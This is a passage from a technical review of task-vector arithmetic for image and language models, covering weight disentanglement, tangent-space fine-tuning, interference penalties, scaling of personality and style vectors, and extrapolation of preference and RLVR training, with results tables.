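Linearity does not guarantee that adding task vectors works, either. The same researchers repeated the addition experiment with networks whose starting weights were random instead of pretrained. After tangent-space fine-tuning, the smallest of these networks scored 27.8 percent on single tasks. Each task vector scaled perfectly linearly, but when all eight were added they destroyed one another's effects, and the combined network scored 3.8 percent, no better than guessing.

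What matters, they concluded, is weight disentanglement: each task vector should change the model only on its own task's inputs. For tasks with non-overlapping sets of inputs D₁, D₂ and so on, a model is weight-disentangled if its output splits into separate parts:

f(x; θ₀ + Σλₜτₜ) = Σgₜ(x; λₜτₜ) + g₀(x)

Here gₜ is zero for every input outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero for every input inside any of the sets. On traffic signs, the model then behaves as if it had only the traffic-sign vector, whatever other vectors have been added or subtracted. On inputs that belong to no task, it behaves like the base model. Subtracting a task's vector therefore has no side effects on other inputs. The definition does not require proportionality, since gₜ can be arbitrarily nonlinear in λ.

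To measure departures from this ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined a disentanglement error for a pair of tasks:

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = E₁[dist(f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁), f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂))] + E₂[dist(f(x; θ₀ + λ₂τ₂), f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂))]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the inputs of each task, and dist is 1 if the two models predict different labels and 0 if they agree. If adding the second vector changes 5 percent of predictions on the first task, and adding the first changes 8 percent on the second, the error is 0.13. With λ₂ = 0 and λ₁ below zero, the formula measures the side effects of a single negation. The first average is then zero, and the second is the share of the second task's inputs on which subtracting the first vector changes the base model's prediction. The measure counts only changed labels, so it excludes shifts in confidence that don't change the predicted label.

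Ordinary CLIP models had low error only near the base weights, and the error grew once both coefficients exceeded 1. Linearized models had low error over much more of the tested range, −3 to 3. Larger models were also better disentangled than smaller ones.

A vector produced by tangent-space fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on its own task with little effect on other tasks. The change in the output at a new input x is a weighted sum over the training examples, and each term depends on the dot product between the derivatives ∇f at x and at that example (the neural tangent kernel). Subtracting the vector therefore has little effect on inputs whose derivatives are nearly at right angles to those of the training data. In a CLIP model trained on satellite photographs, the components of the kernel that represented the task were much stronger on satellite photographs than on pictures of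 cars. This separation was far weaker in randomly initialized networks, which suggests that pretraining creates it.

### Penalizing interference directly

If linearity doesn't prevent interference, training can penalize interference as well. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, showed that in a linearized model the vectors of tasks A and B leave each other's outputs alone when

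τ_Aᵀ∇f(x_B; θ₀) = 0 and τ_Bᵀ∇f(x_A; θ₀) = 0

for all inputs x_A and x_B. They call the size of these products the τ-Jacobian product, and add it to the training loss of tangent-space fine-tuning:

loss = task loss + β Σ‖(θ − θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x_other; θ₀)‖²

The sum runs over the other tasks, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training needs example inputs from those tasks but no labels. Penalizing every task at every step took 2.03 seconds per step, compared with 0.36 for tangent-space fine-tuning alone. Yoshida and colleagues therefore penalized one task at a time in rotation, which took 0.37 seconds per step.

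They also proved that, with a standard loss such as cross-entropy, the loss of a linearized model is a convex function of λ, meaning that its curve never bends downward. If training has found the minimum at λ = 1, the loss must rise steadily as λ falls to zero and beyond. Forgetting therefore has no natural stopping point, at λ = −1 or anywhere else, and the experimenter needs a control task to decide when to stop.

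Results at a fixed λ = −1, which is not tuned to preserve accuracy on the control task, separate the effect of linearity from that of the penalty. The figures are again target and control accuracy on the image tasks, in percent.

| Version at λ = −1 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.3 / 66.7 | 65.1 / 77.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10.9 / 44.7 | 15.2 / 68.6 |
| Tangent-space fine-tuning | 6.3 / 57.2 | 3.0 / 67.9 |
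| Tangent-space with τ-Jacobian penalty | 11.8 / 62.5 | 15.1 / 75.1 |

Tangent-space fine-tuning cuts the loss of control accuracy from 22 points to 9.5 on the small model. On the large model, it causes more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning but lowers control accuracy just as much. The penalty reduces that loss to 4.2 points on the small model and 2.2 on the large one, but it also weakens the forgetting at this λ. When Yoshida and colleagues searched as far as λ = −3 under the 95 percent rule, target accuracy fell to 6.7 percent on the small model and 3.7 percent on the large one with the penalty, compared with 11.8 and 8.3 percent without it.

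The control results somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit, because ImageNet was among the datasets it used in training. An experimenter can protect abilities chosen in advance, but a deployed model has many abilities that no one thought to list. In one addition experiment, the penalty partly protected a satellite-image task outside the six whose vectors were added. Accuracy on that task fell from 60.2 to 54.3 percent with the penalty and to 46.6 percent without it.

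### Costs, and methods that try to avoid them

Tangent-space fine-tuning limits what a model can learn. The derivatives are frozen, so training can only reweight features that the base model already responds to. This reduced accuracy only slightly in most of the CLIP experiments, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a larger drop on an image model pretrained with ordinary ImageNet labels. Adding eight tangent-space vectors to that model preserved more of the single-task accuracy than adding eight ordinary ones (66.1 percent against 52.2), but its absolute accuracy was lower (41.8 percent against 54.9).

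It also takes more computing, because each answer requires calculating the derivative term alongside the base model's output and adding the two. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that training took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Running the finished model took twice as long on ViT-B/32 and 3.2 times as long on ViT-L/14. This slowdown is permanent, because reverting to the ordinary network would give up the exact linearity.

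**Partial linearization** applies the first-order approximation only to a LoRA adapter. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that a method of this kind by Tang and colleagues (2023) could make their own more efficient, but they did not test the combination or measure negation with it. If the expansion starts from LoRA's usual initial values, with B at zero and A at some random A₀, the first-order change in the product BA is BA₀, because any change in A is multiplied by the initial B, which is zero. Multiplying B by λ therefore scales the update by exactly λ, without the squared coefficients that arise from scaling both matrices.

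**Attention-only fine-tuning** freezes most of the network. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, train just its four weight matrices (query, key, value and output). They chose these because post-hoc linearization reduced accuracy much less after attention-only training than after training the whole model. The result is still only approximately linear. An attention score multiplies the output of the query matrix by the output of the key matrix, so editing both produces a λ² term even before the softmax. In a comparison by Sommariva and colleagues, negating attention-only vectors lowered target accuracy on ViT-B/32 to 16.7 percent, compared with 20.4 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. On ViT-L/14 the two were almost equal, at 17.9 and 18.1 percent.

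**OrthoReg**, from Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, adds a penalty on the shape of each weight update:

loss = task loss + β Σ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

The sum runs over the trained layers, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of ΔW are orthogonal and have length 1. For a 2 × 2 update, it is 0 if the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 2 if both are (1, 0). Unlike the τ-Jacobian penalty, it needs no data from other tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that updates with this structure also tend to be nearly orthogonal across tasks, which reduces interference to first order. Their proof assumes that the network is close to linear, but the penalty doesn't make it more linear.

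On ViT-B/32, OrthoReg improved the negation of ordinary task vectors, lowering target accuracy from 25.1 to 18.6 percent. It made almost no difference for tangent-space fine-tuning (11.5 against 11.4 percent). The biggest gain was with attention-only vectors on ViT-L/14, where target accuracy fell from 24.9 to 14.7 percent, but that comparison may overstate OrthoReg's benefit. Without OrthoReg, the model's control accuracy was 76.4 percent, above the minimum of about 73.6 percent under the 95 percent rule, so a stronger subtraction could have removed more of the skill. Sommariva and colleagues, who searched as far as λ = −2, reached a target accuracy of 17.9 percent with attention-only vectors and no OrthoReg.

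**Distilled linearization** trains an ordinary network to imitate a linearized one. Sommariva and colleagues call their version DELTA. It trains two models together from the same base weights:

- The teacher is a tangent-space model. Its loss combines the task loss with a penalty on how much its weight changes would alter outputs on a broad reference dataset.
- The student is an ordinary network. It has the same two loss terms plus a third, the squared distance between its last hidden layer and the teacher's. At each step, training draws a random λ between 0.5 and 1 and compares the two models with both task vectors scaled by that λ.

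The penalty has the form (θ − θ₀)ᵀG(θ − θ₀), where the matrix G summarizes how sensitive the base model's outputs are to each combination of weight changes, averaged over the reference data. For images, that data came from ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset related to the control task, so this penalty also discouraged changes to something close to what the experiment measured. Each training step takes nearly four times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning and uses twice the memory, but only the student is kept after training, and it runs as fast as an ordinary network.

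Sommariva and colleagues compared the methods under one protocol. TAK, one of their comparison methods, works in the tangent space and penalizes interference using a compressed summary of the other tasks' derivatives instead of those tasks' data.

| Method | ViT-B/32 target / control | ViT-L/14 target / control |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4 / 63.3 | 65.0 / 75.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.4 / 60.5 | 18.1 / 72.3 |
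| Attention-only | 16.7 / 60.8 | 17.9 / 73.3 |
| Tangent-space | 9.3 / 60.5 | 7.1 / 72.1 |
| Tangent-space with τ-Jacobian penalty | 3.0 / 60.6 | 1.8 / 74.2 |
| TAK | 2.8 / 61.5 | 3.2 / 73.6 |
| DELTA | 9.6 / 62.1 | 11.7 / 74.7 |
| DELTA without the teacher | 16.8 / 62.4 | 19.0 / 74.9 |
| DELTA without the penalty | 14.2 / 61.1 | 13.2 / 72.9 |

DELTA forgets about halfway between ordinary and tangent-space fine-tuning on the large model, and nearly as much as tangent-space fine-tuning on the small one. It damages the control task less than either method. The last two rows each remove one component of DELTA. Without the teacher, and so without pressure toward linearity, DELTA forgets no more than ordinary fine-tuning on the large model but still preserves control accuracy. Without the penalty, it forgets much more than ordinary fine-tuning but preserves little extra control accuracy. In these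 experiments, linearity mainly makes the subtraction effective, and the penalty mainly limits its side effects.

DELTA still performs much worse than the penalized tangent-space methods at negation, although it matches or beats them when adding vectors on the same eight tasks. One possible reason is that the student learns to imitate the teacher only for λ between 0.5 and 1, so training never directly teaches it to respond linearly when λ is negative.

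The lowest target accuracies in the table, 3.0 and 1.8 percent, are below chance. Random guessing would average about 4.7 percent across the eight tasks, which have between 10 and 397 classes. A model that had lost the skill should score near that level, so the lower scores suggest that the model still has information about the right label and uses it to choose a different one. Exact reversal of the outputs would produce this behavior, which does not resemble forgetting well.

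### Evidence from language models

These results from image tasks are hard to apply to behavioral traits because the definition of weight disentanglement requires tasks with separate inputs, such as pictures of cars and pictures of digits. Behavioral traits can share inputs with other abilities. A request for feedback on a weak poem is an occasion for both flattery and sound judgment, and an extraversion vector is meant to work on every prompt. Confining a vector's effect to its own inputs cannot protect other abilities that the model needs for those inputs.

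The one negation experiment on a language-model trait concerns toxicity. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on toxic internet comments, subtracted the resulting vector, and had the model write 1,000 texts from a provocative opening phrase. They counted the toxic texts with the Detoxify classifier and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text as a control. In the tuned condition, they picked the strongest subtraction that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the base model's.

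| Method | Toxic texts, tuned λ | Perplexity, tuned λ | Toxic texts, λ = −1 | Perplexity, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13 | 29.4 | 13 | 29.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11 | 29.7 | 0 | 95.7 |
| Tangent-space | 9 | 29.6 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Tangent-space with τ-Jacobian penalty | 4 | 29.9 | 5 | 30.7 |

With tuned λ, the counts of 13, 11 and 9 are too close to tell apart in samples of this size. The drop to 4 is harder to attribute to chance, but it is based on a handful of texts from a small, old model. The results at λ = −1 are clearer, and only the penalty kept the increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text small. Tangent-space fine-tuning guarantees that the logits respond exactly linearly to λ, but subtraction still more than doubled perplexity because the logits for the Wikipedia text also moved in proportion to λ, in a direction that made its words less likely.

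The evidence that tangent-space fine-tuning smooths a trait's response is somewhat better for positive coefficients. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, combined it with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Erdogan trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct separately for helpfulness and for verbosity, where a higher coefficient favors shorter answers, then kept the helpfulness vector at λ = 1 and raised the verbosity vector's coefficient from 0 to 5. A reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, scored the answers to 100 prompts.

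With the tangent-space vectors, the helpfulness and verbosity scores changed smoothly as the coefficient rose. With ordinary task vectors, some settings caused sudden jumps or a collapse in helpfulness, although a few reached lower verbosity than the tangent-space model did. Tangent-space training took about 3.5 hours per trait, compared with 2.5 for ordinary training. Erdogan tested only positive coefficients, so the experiment doesn't show whether subtracting the verbosity vector would lengthen answers by a matching amount.

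Sommariva and colleagues repeated this sweep with a distilled student, trained with the teacher but without the penalty. Its trade-off between the two reward scores closely matched that of the tangent-space model, and it took no more compute to run than an ordinary network. The student assigned a higher probability to the answer people preferred slightly less often than the tangent-space model did, but more often than models edited with ordinary task vectors.

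## What happens to a trait as the coefficient rises from zero past one

When researchers scale up a task vector from ordinary fine-tuning, the trait usually grows steadily from λ = 0 to at least λ = 1, even though nothing in the training keeps the response to λ linear. Studies differ more on the exact shape of the curve and on how far λ can rise past 1 before the model's text deteriorates.

### Personality vectors from 0.1 to 2.0

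Sun and colleagues tested scaling directly on behavioral traits. They used Big5-Chat, a set of 100,000 dialogues divided into ten groups, one for a high and one for a low level of each Big Five trait. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group separately, which gave ten task vectors, and added each vector to the base model at 20 values of λ from 0.1 to 2.0. The resulting 200 models answered the interview questions under a system prompt that told them to imagine being a real person. GPT-4o rated the replies, and on a sample of 400, its ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of human raters.

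At λ = 1, the scores were:

| Trait | Low-trait vector | Base model | High-trait vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.06 | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.02 | 3.65 | 4.89 |
| Extraversion | 1.95 | 2.80 | 4.48 |
| Agreeableness | 1.33 | 4.24 | 4.69 |
| Neuroticism | 2.20 | 2.57 | 4.38 |

Over the full sweep, the correlation between λ and the questionnaire score was above 0.9, and agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. A competing method that adjusts individual neurons moved agreeableness only between 3.0 and 4.2. The left half of the sweep's graph shows the low-trait vectors at positive coefficients, although it looks like a range of λ from −2 to 0. Sun and colleagues tested subtraction separately.

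As the λ³ example showed, a correlation this high is evidence of a steady trend, but not of proportionality. Over these 20 values, a score that rose linearly until λ = 1.2 and then stayed flat would still have a correlation of 0.93 with λ.

The agreeableness scores level off. The low-agreeableness vector lowers the score from 4.24 to 1.33 at λ = 1, a drop of 2.91 points. The lowest score in the sweep was about 1.1, so doubling λ lowered the score by at most about another 0.2 points. A proportional response would have reached −1.58 at λ = 2, but the scale's minimum is 1. The high-openness vector raises the openness score to the maximum of 5.0 at λ = 1, so a larger λ cannot raise it further.

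The text kept changing after the questionnaire score had nearly stopped rising. At λ = 1, the low-agreeableness model said it was interested only in people who could help it achieve its goal. At λ = 2, it wrote, "I'm a winner, and you're just a pawn in my game." A developer who relied on the questionnaire alone would conclude that the second half of the sweep did almost nothing.

For a single vector, Sun and colleagues found no notable change in scores on AlpacaEval, the instruction-following benchmark, at any coefficient λ up to 2.0. But when they added five vectors at once, one for each trait, AlpacaEval scores fell once the coefficients summed to more than 2.0, so they kept each coefficient between 0.1 and 0.4. The average correlation between coefficient and score was then only 0.58. It rose to 0.65 when they randomly deleted half the entries of each vector and doubled the rest, which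 reduces interference between vectors.

Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker control to overlap among the ten vectors, which had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another (0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction). The narrow range of coefficients probably contributes too, because a smaller change in a trait is harder to distinguish from noise. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed similar patterns for single and combined vectors.

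### Moving between two opposite styles

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis had earlier mapped the curves for five writing styles (politeness, formality, simplicity, positive sentiment and humor). For each style, they fine-tuned two LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B in opposite directions. The simplicity adapters, for example, were trained on short children's stories and on chapters of novels. Each interpolated model continued 1,000 story prompts three times, and the score was a classifier's probability that the text had the style being tested.

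Between the two fine-tunes, politeness, formality and simplicity rose roughly in a straight line. Sentiment and humor also rose throughout, but flattened near both ends. Some flattening is expected when the fine-tunes score close to 0 or 1. Longer training may have pushed the sentiment adapters further into the flat region, since they trained for 20 passes through their data and the others for one, but humor also flattened after a single pass.

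Zero on their scale, as noted earlier, is the opposite fine-tune and not the base model. At an interpolation weight of α = 2, the polite vector has a coefficient of 2 and the impolite one −1, and at α = −1 the two values swap. The coefficients always add up to 1, which makes this an easier test than scaling a single vector. Let c be the average of the two task vectors and d half their difference, so that the polite vector is c + d and the impolite one is c − d. The combined edit is then

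ατ₊ + (1 − α)τ₋ = c + (2α − 1)d

Interpolating between the polite and impolite fine-tunes changes only the contrast between them, while anything they share, such as the format of the training texts, stays at a constant strength. Scaling one vector to λ = 2 doubles both the contrast and the shared part. A linear change between polite and impolite therefore doesn't show that politeness grows linearly from the base model.

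Beyond the two fine-tunes, the scores changed predictably only down to about α = −1 and up to about α = 2. Further out, they became erratic, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose sharply from its usual level of about 5, and the generated text used a less varied vocabulary. By the formula above, the contrast d is three times as strong at α = 2 as in the polite fine-tune.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis also compared interpolated models with models retrained on mixed data. For instance, they compared a model interpolated at a weight of 0.3 with one trained on 30 percent polite and 70 percent impolite text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of interpolated and retrained models differed by 0.051 on average. The gap was smallest for formality (0.006) and largest for humor (0.105). Blending the output probabilities of the same fine-tunes, the main alternative to interpolation, gave an average gap of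 0.109. Interpolation therefore approximates training on mixed data, whether or not the trait score changes linearly with the weight.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, applied the same formula to Qwen2.5-3B with interpolation weights from −0.5 to 1.5. They measured how far each curve departed from a straight line, using normalized mean squared error so that styles could be compared. A perfectly straight response would score 0.

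| Style of chat answers | How they scored it | Deviation from a straight line (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence complexity | distance between grammatically linked words | 0.13 |
| Vocabulary difficulty | syllables per word | 0.15 |
| Length | number of tokens | 1.34 |
| Sentiment | classifier | 1.49 |
| Politeness | classifier | 1.58 |

Politeness had the largest deviation here, though its curve was roughly straight in the earlier study. The two studies used different base models, training texts and classifiers, so whether a curve is straight seems to depend more on the whole setup than on the trait. The results for length also suggest this, with a deviation of 1.34 for chat answers but only 0.10 for math solutions and 0.31 for computer code.

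In one example from Wang and colleagues, the two fine-tuned models averaged 1.60 and 1.94 syllables per word when answering a question. A blend of the two averaged 1.76, and extrapolating in each direction gave 1.12 and 2.31, respectively simpler and harder than either training set. They also added the difference between the two fine-tunes to other models. There, a coefficient of zero leaves the receiving model unchanged, as λ = 0 does for an ordinary task vector.

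### Requesting an exact level of a trait

Making a model 70 percent extraverted requires knowing which λ produces that level, whereas making it somewhat more extraverted only requires that the trait rise reliably with λ. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Fusian*, tested how well scaled personality vectors produce requested trait levels in Qwen3-14B. They used the Myers-Briggs scheme, which describes personality by four pairs of opposites such as Thinking and Feeling. The correlation between requested and measured levels averaged 0.62. It was 0.84 for both Thinking and Feeling but −0.15 for Intuition, so requests for more Intuition tended to produce slightly less of it.

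Chen and Pan's own system, Fusian, replaces the single coefficient with a learned mixture:

1. They fine-tune a LoRA adapter for one trait, save a copy after every training step, and measure the trait in each copy with the questionnaire.
2. They discard copies from stretches where the score fluctuates, and keep ten that cover the range of scores evenly.
3. A small neural network takes the requested percentage and outputs ten mixing weights that add up to 1.
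4. Reinforcement learning rewards the network when the mixed adapter's measured score lands close to the request.

None of the mixing weights can be negative, so Fusian only ever interpolates.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Correlation with request |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled personality vector | 11.36 | 0.62 |
| Closest saved adapter | 10.18 | 0.69 |
| Fusian | 6.79 | 0.88 |

When Chen and Pan replaced the learned mixture with a straight-line blend of the two adapters nearest to the request, the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.53 and the average error doubled to 10 points. These figures appear to be for Feeling alone, since the full system's results match those reported for that trait. They conclude that weights map nonlinearly to trait intensity, which makes a fixed coefficient inadequate.

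The Feeling scores measured during training suggest one reason straight-line blending did poorly. The score was 61 percent at step 3, fell to 51 percent by step 6, then rose to about 96 percent at step 38 and 100 percent at step 119. Two adapters with neighboring scores can therefore come from different points in training, and a model halfway between them may not have a score halfway between theirs.

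The scoring may also exaggerate the nonlinearity. Each non-neutral answer earns points for one side of a pair, and the score is one side's share of all points. A model that gives 48 neutral answers out of 50 and leans slightly in opposite directions on the other two scores 50 percent. If one of those two answers also becomes neutral, the score jumps to 0 or 100 percent. Fusian has an advantage on this test because Chen and Pan trained its network on the same questionnaire, so it could learn the quirks of those questions. Several prompting methods also produced negative correlations on Intuition, so the difficulty there may have more to do with the trait or its test than with scaling weights.

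### Amplifying an adapter up to three times

Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, tested values of λ further above 1, but measured perplexity rather than a trait score. Their adapters leave the weight matrices unchanged. Each one normalizes the hidden state between two layers, multiplies it by a low-rank matrix, scales the result by λ and adds it back to the hidden state. They present the ability to adjust an adapter's strength this way as something weight-space adapters lack, but LoRA also allows it, by multiplying ΔW by λ. The table gives the perplexity of a small Qwen model on the kind of code it learned from.

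| λ | Adapters at six layers | Adapter at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

Setting λ = 0.5 gives most of the improvement in the logarithm of perplexity, 86 percent with six adapters and 82 percent with one. This logarithm is the average prediction error, which training minimizes with the adapter at λ = 1, so the curve should be flat near that point. If the curve were a parabola with its minimum at λ = 1, λ = 0.5 would give 75 percent of the improvement and λ = 2 would give none.

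With six adapters, the model is worse than the base model at λ = 2 and collapses at λ = 3. With one adapter, it returns to the base model's level only at about λ = 3. Ekin and colleagues suspect that the damage accumulates across layers, though they don't have a full explanation. That would fit the fact that later adapters receive hidden states that earlier ones have already shifted.

Unlike perplexity on the training data, a trait score need not be at its best at λ = 1. Flattery can keep increasing as λ rises well past the point where the model stops fitting the flattering examples it was trained on. A developer who wants a strong trait has to decide how much loss of fluency to accept.

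### Extrapolating preference training

Developers have also used λ above 1 to improve models in general. Preference training teaches a model to favor the kinds of answers that people rate highly, usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, proposed going further in the same direction without more training. Their method, ExPO, takes the model before preference training (θ₀) and after it (θ₁) and computes

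θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

The difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the task vector τ of preference training, so θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀) equals θ₀ + (1 + α)τ, and λ is 1 + α. The value of α was chosen from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 by generating answers to a set of development prompts with each and keeping the one with the highest average score from a reward model. The search therefore covered only λ = 1.1 to λ = 1.5.

The justification is a first-order Taylor expansion. If Ω(θ) is how well the model with weights θ satisfies human preferences, then Ω(θ₁ + ατ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α∇Ω(θ₁)·τ. A small step past λ = 1 helps if Ω is still rising there. Zheng and colleagues argue that it often is, partly because preference training usually penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point. The expansion doesn't show how large a step is safe, so α has to be found by search.

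ExPO improved all twelve released models tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks of answer quality. On one of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4, and a length-controlled version of the score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The largest length-controlled gain was 4.5 percentage points. One model's uncorrected win rate rose by 10.1 points but its length-controlled rate rose by only 2.4, which suggests that much of that model's improvement came from longer answers.

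In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained the same starting model on different shares of one preference dataset before extrapolating:

| Share of preference data | Length-controlled win rate at λ = 1 | After ExPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

After extrapolation, the model trained on 20 percent of the data outperformed the fully trained one, even when that model was extrapolated too. The model trained on 40 percent gained little. A very small α made its answers much longer, and its reward score soon stopped improving. Zheng and colleagues think it had learned that preferred answers tend to be long, and that extrapolation amplified this tendency. Raising the learning rate or training for more passes caused a similar problem. λ multiplies everything in the task vector, including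 tendencies the developer never intended to teach.

Extrapolation also failed when preference training wasn't what separated the two models. Extrapolating from a pretrained model past its instruction-tuned version lowered the reward score. Extrapolating between two instruction-tuned models with different pretrained bases easily caused collapse, and pairs that developers had trained separately didn't benefit either.

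### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math. Researchers extrapolate from earlier training steps to later ones, hoping to skip most of the training. If the weights moved in a straight line at constant speed, they would equal θ₀ + (t/T)τ after t steps, where τ is the change after T steps. Setting λ = 2 would then predict the model after 2T steps.

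Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that weights change roughly linearly during training. They fitted a straight line to each weight over the course of training and calculated R², the share of the weight's variation that the line explains. In 13 setups, R² was typically above 0.7. The log-probabilities of words in a fixed set of texts were about as linear. For example, "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely. Since both weights and log-probabilities change roughly linearly with training time, the log-probabilities must also be roughly linear in λ along this path.

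For supervised fine-tuning of the same model, R² for the weights was only about 0.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in RLVR, which rewards or penalizes a whole answer according to its final result and so gives a very unreliable signal for any single word. Over many steps the noise cancels out, leaving a steady drift toward the most common successful patterns. The personality vectors of Sun and colleagues come from supervised fine-tuning, so a model at λ = 0.5 probably doesn't match the model halfway through training. Behavior could still change linearly with λ, but the training run provides no evidence about that.

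Wang and colleagues matched the results of ordinary training 6.1 times faster by extrapolating weights this way, as long as they periodically returned to real training to correct course.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, extrapolated without such corrections. For each weight matrix, their method finds the single direction that explains most of the change over the first training steps, fits a line to the distance traveled along it, and extends that line. This works like a denoised task vector with a separate λ for each matrix. The distance was nearly linear in training time, with R² above 0.98 for most matrices. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, on a math test of later models predicted from the first 50 or 125 steps. Real training lasted 500 steps.

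| Model | Base / real step 500 | Steps observed | Predicted step 500 | Predicted step 750 | Predicted step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 / 71.5 | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| | | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 / 85.5 | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| | | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 / 88.5 | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| | | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

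Every prediction for step 500 was within four points of the score from real training. Beyond step 500, results varied by model and were hard to predict. With 50 observed steps, the 8-billion-parameter model fell far below its own base model by step 1,000, while with 125 it stayed close to its best score. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the longer observation window gave the worse result. These are math scores from one family of models, so they may not carry over to behavioral traits.

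Predicting step 500 from 50 steps means multiplying the observed change by about ten, far more than the 1.5 at which ExPO's search stopped. But a full training run is 500 steps, so step 500 corresponds to λ = 1 on that scale, below the 1.5 and 2 at which the failures appear.

### Choosing which coefficients to test

Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, trait scores mostly rise without reversals, though exceptions such as Intuition vary by trait and test. Past λ = 1, the trait often keeps growing until its score reaches the end of the scale or the text breaks down. The breakdown typically begins between λ = 1.5 and λ = 3, but it can come sooner. When Gröger and colleagues doubled a constant vector added to the hidden states, most of the gain in trait score disappeared. Because λ multiplies whatever change training made, a value that was safe for a lightly trained vector may be too large for one from a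 longer run.

Testing only λ = 0 and λ = 1 cannot reveal any curvature, since a straight line always fits two points. Testing only 0 and 2 would suggest that Ekin and colleagues' six adapters harm the model, even though they cut perplexity by two-thirds at λ = 1. A reasonable first set is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, with a control task at each value. Two or three more values can then be added where the trait changes fastest or where the control score starts to fall. Each trait and each base model needs its own set.

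The right spacing between tested coefficients depends on the precision required. If the curve is smooth, halving the spacing cuts the error of linear interpolation to about a quarter. In the poem example, the true probability of praise at λ = 0.5 is 21 percent, while a straight line from λ = 0 to λ = 1 predicts 31 percent, an error of 10 points. If λ = 0.5 is also measured, the error at λ = 0.25 is only 2.5 points. With 100 sampled answers per coefficient, random variation in a rate near 20 percent is about 4 points, so at a spacing of 0.5, sampling more answers helps more than testing more coefficients.

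## Subtracting a vector to remove a skill or toxic language

Ilharco and colleagues ran the original negation experiments in 2022 on image classifiers and GPT-2, and many later negation studies reuse their setup.

### Forgetting an image task

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on each of the eight image tasks that the tangent-space researchers later used. They subtracted each task vector from the base model and measured accuracy on that task (the target) and on ImageNet (the control). They chose λ by the 95 percent rule described earlier, which limits the loss of ImageNet accuracy. The table shows average accuracy for the largest model, ViT-L/14.

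| Version | Target accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the target (λ = 1) | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer. Both lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, but the random vector lowered target accuracy by 3.9 points and the task vector by 45.8, so the forgetting depends on the direction of the edit as well as its size.

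Gradient ascent trains the model to get the task wrong by raising the training loss instead of lowering it. On image tasks, it removed the skill more completely than subtraction did but ruined the model for everything else. The comparison is uneven because Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced the subtraction method, tuned λ for subtraction but show gradient ascent at full strength. When they also scaled down the gradient-ascent change by interpolating back toward the base model, it gave a better trade-off than subtraction between forgetting the task and keeping other skills.

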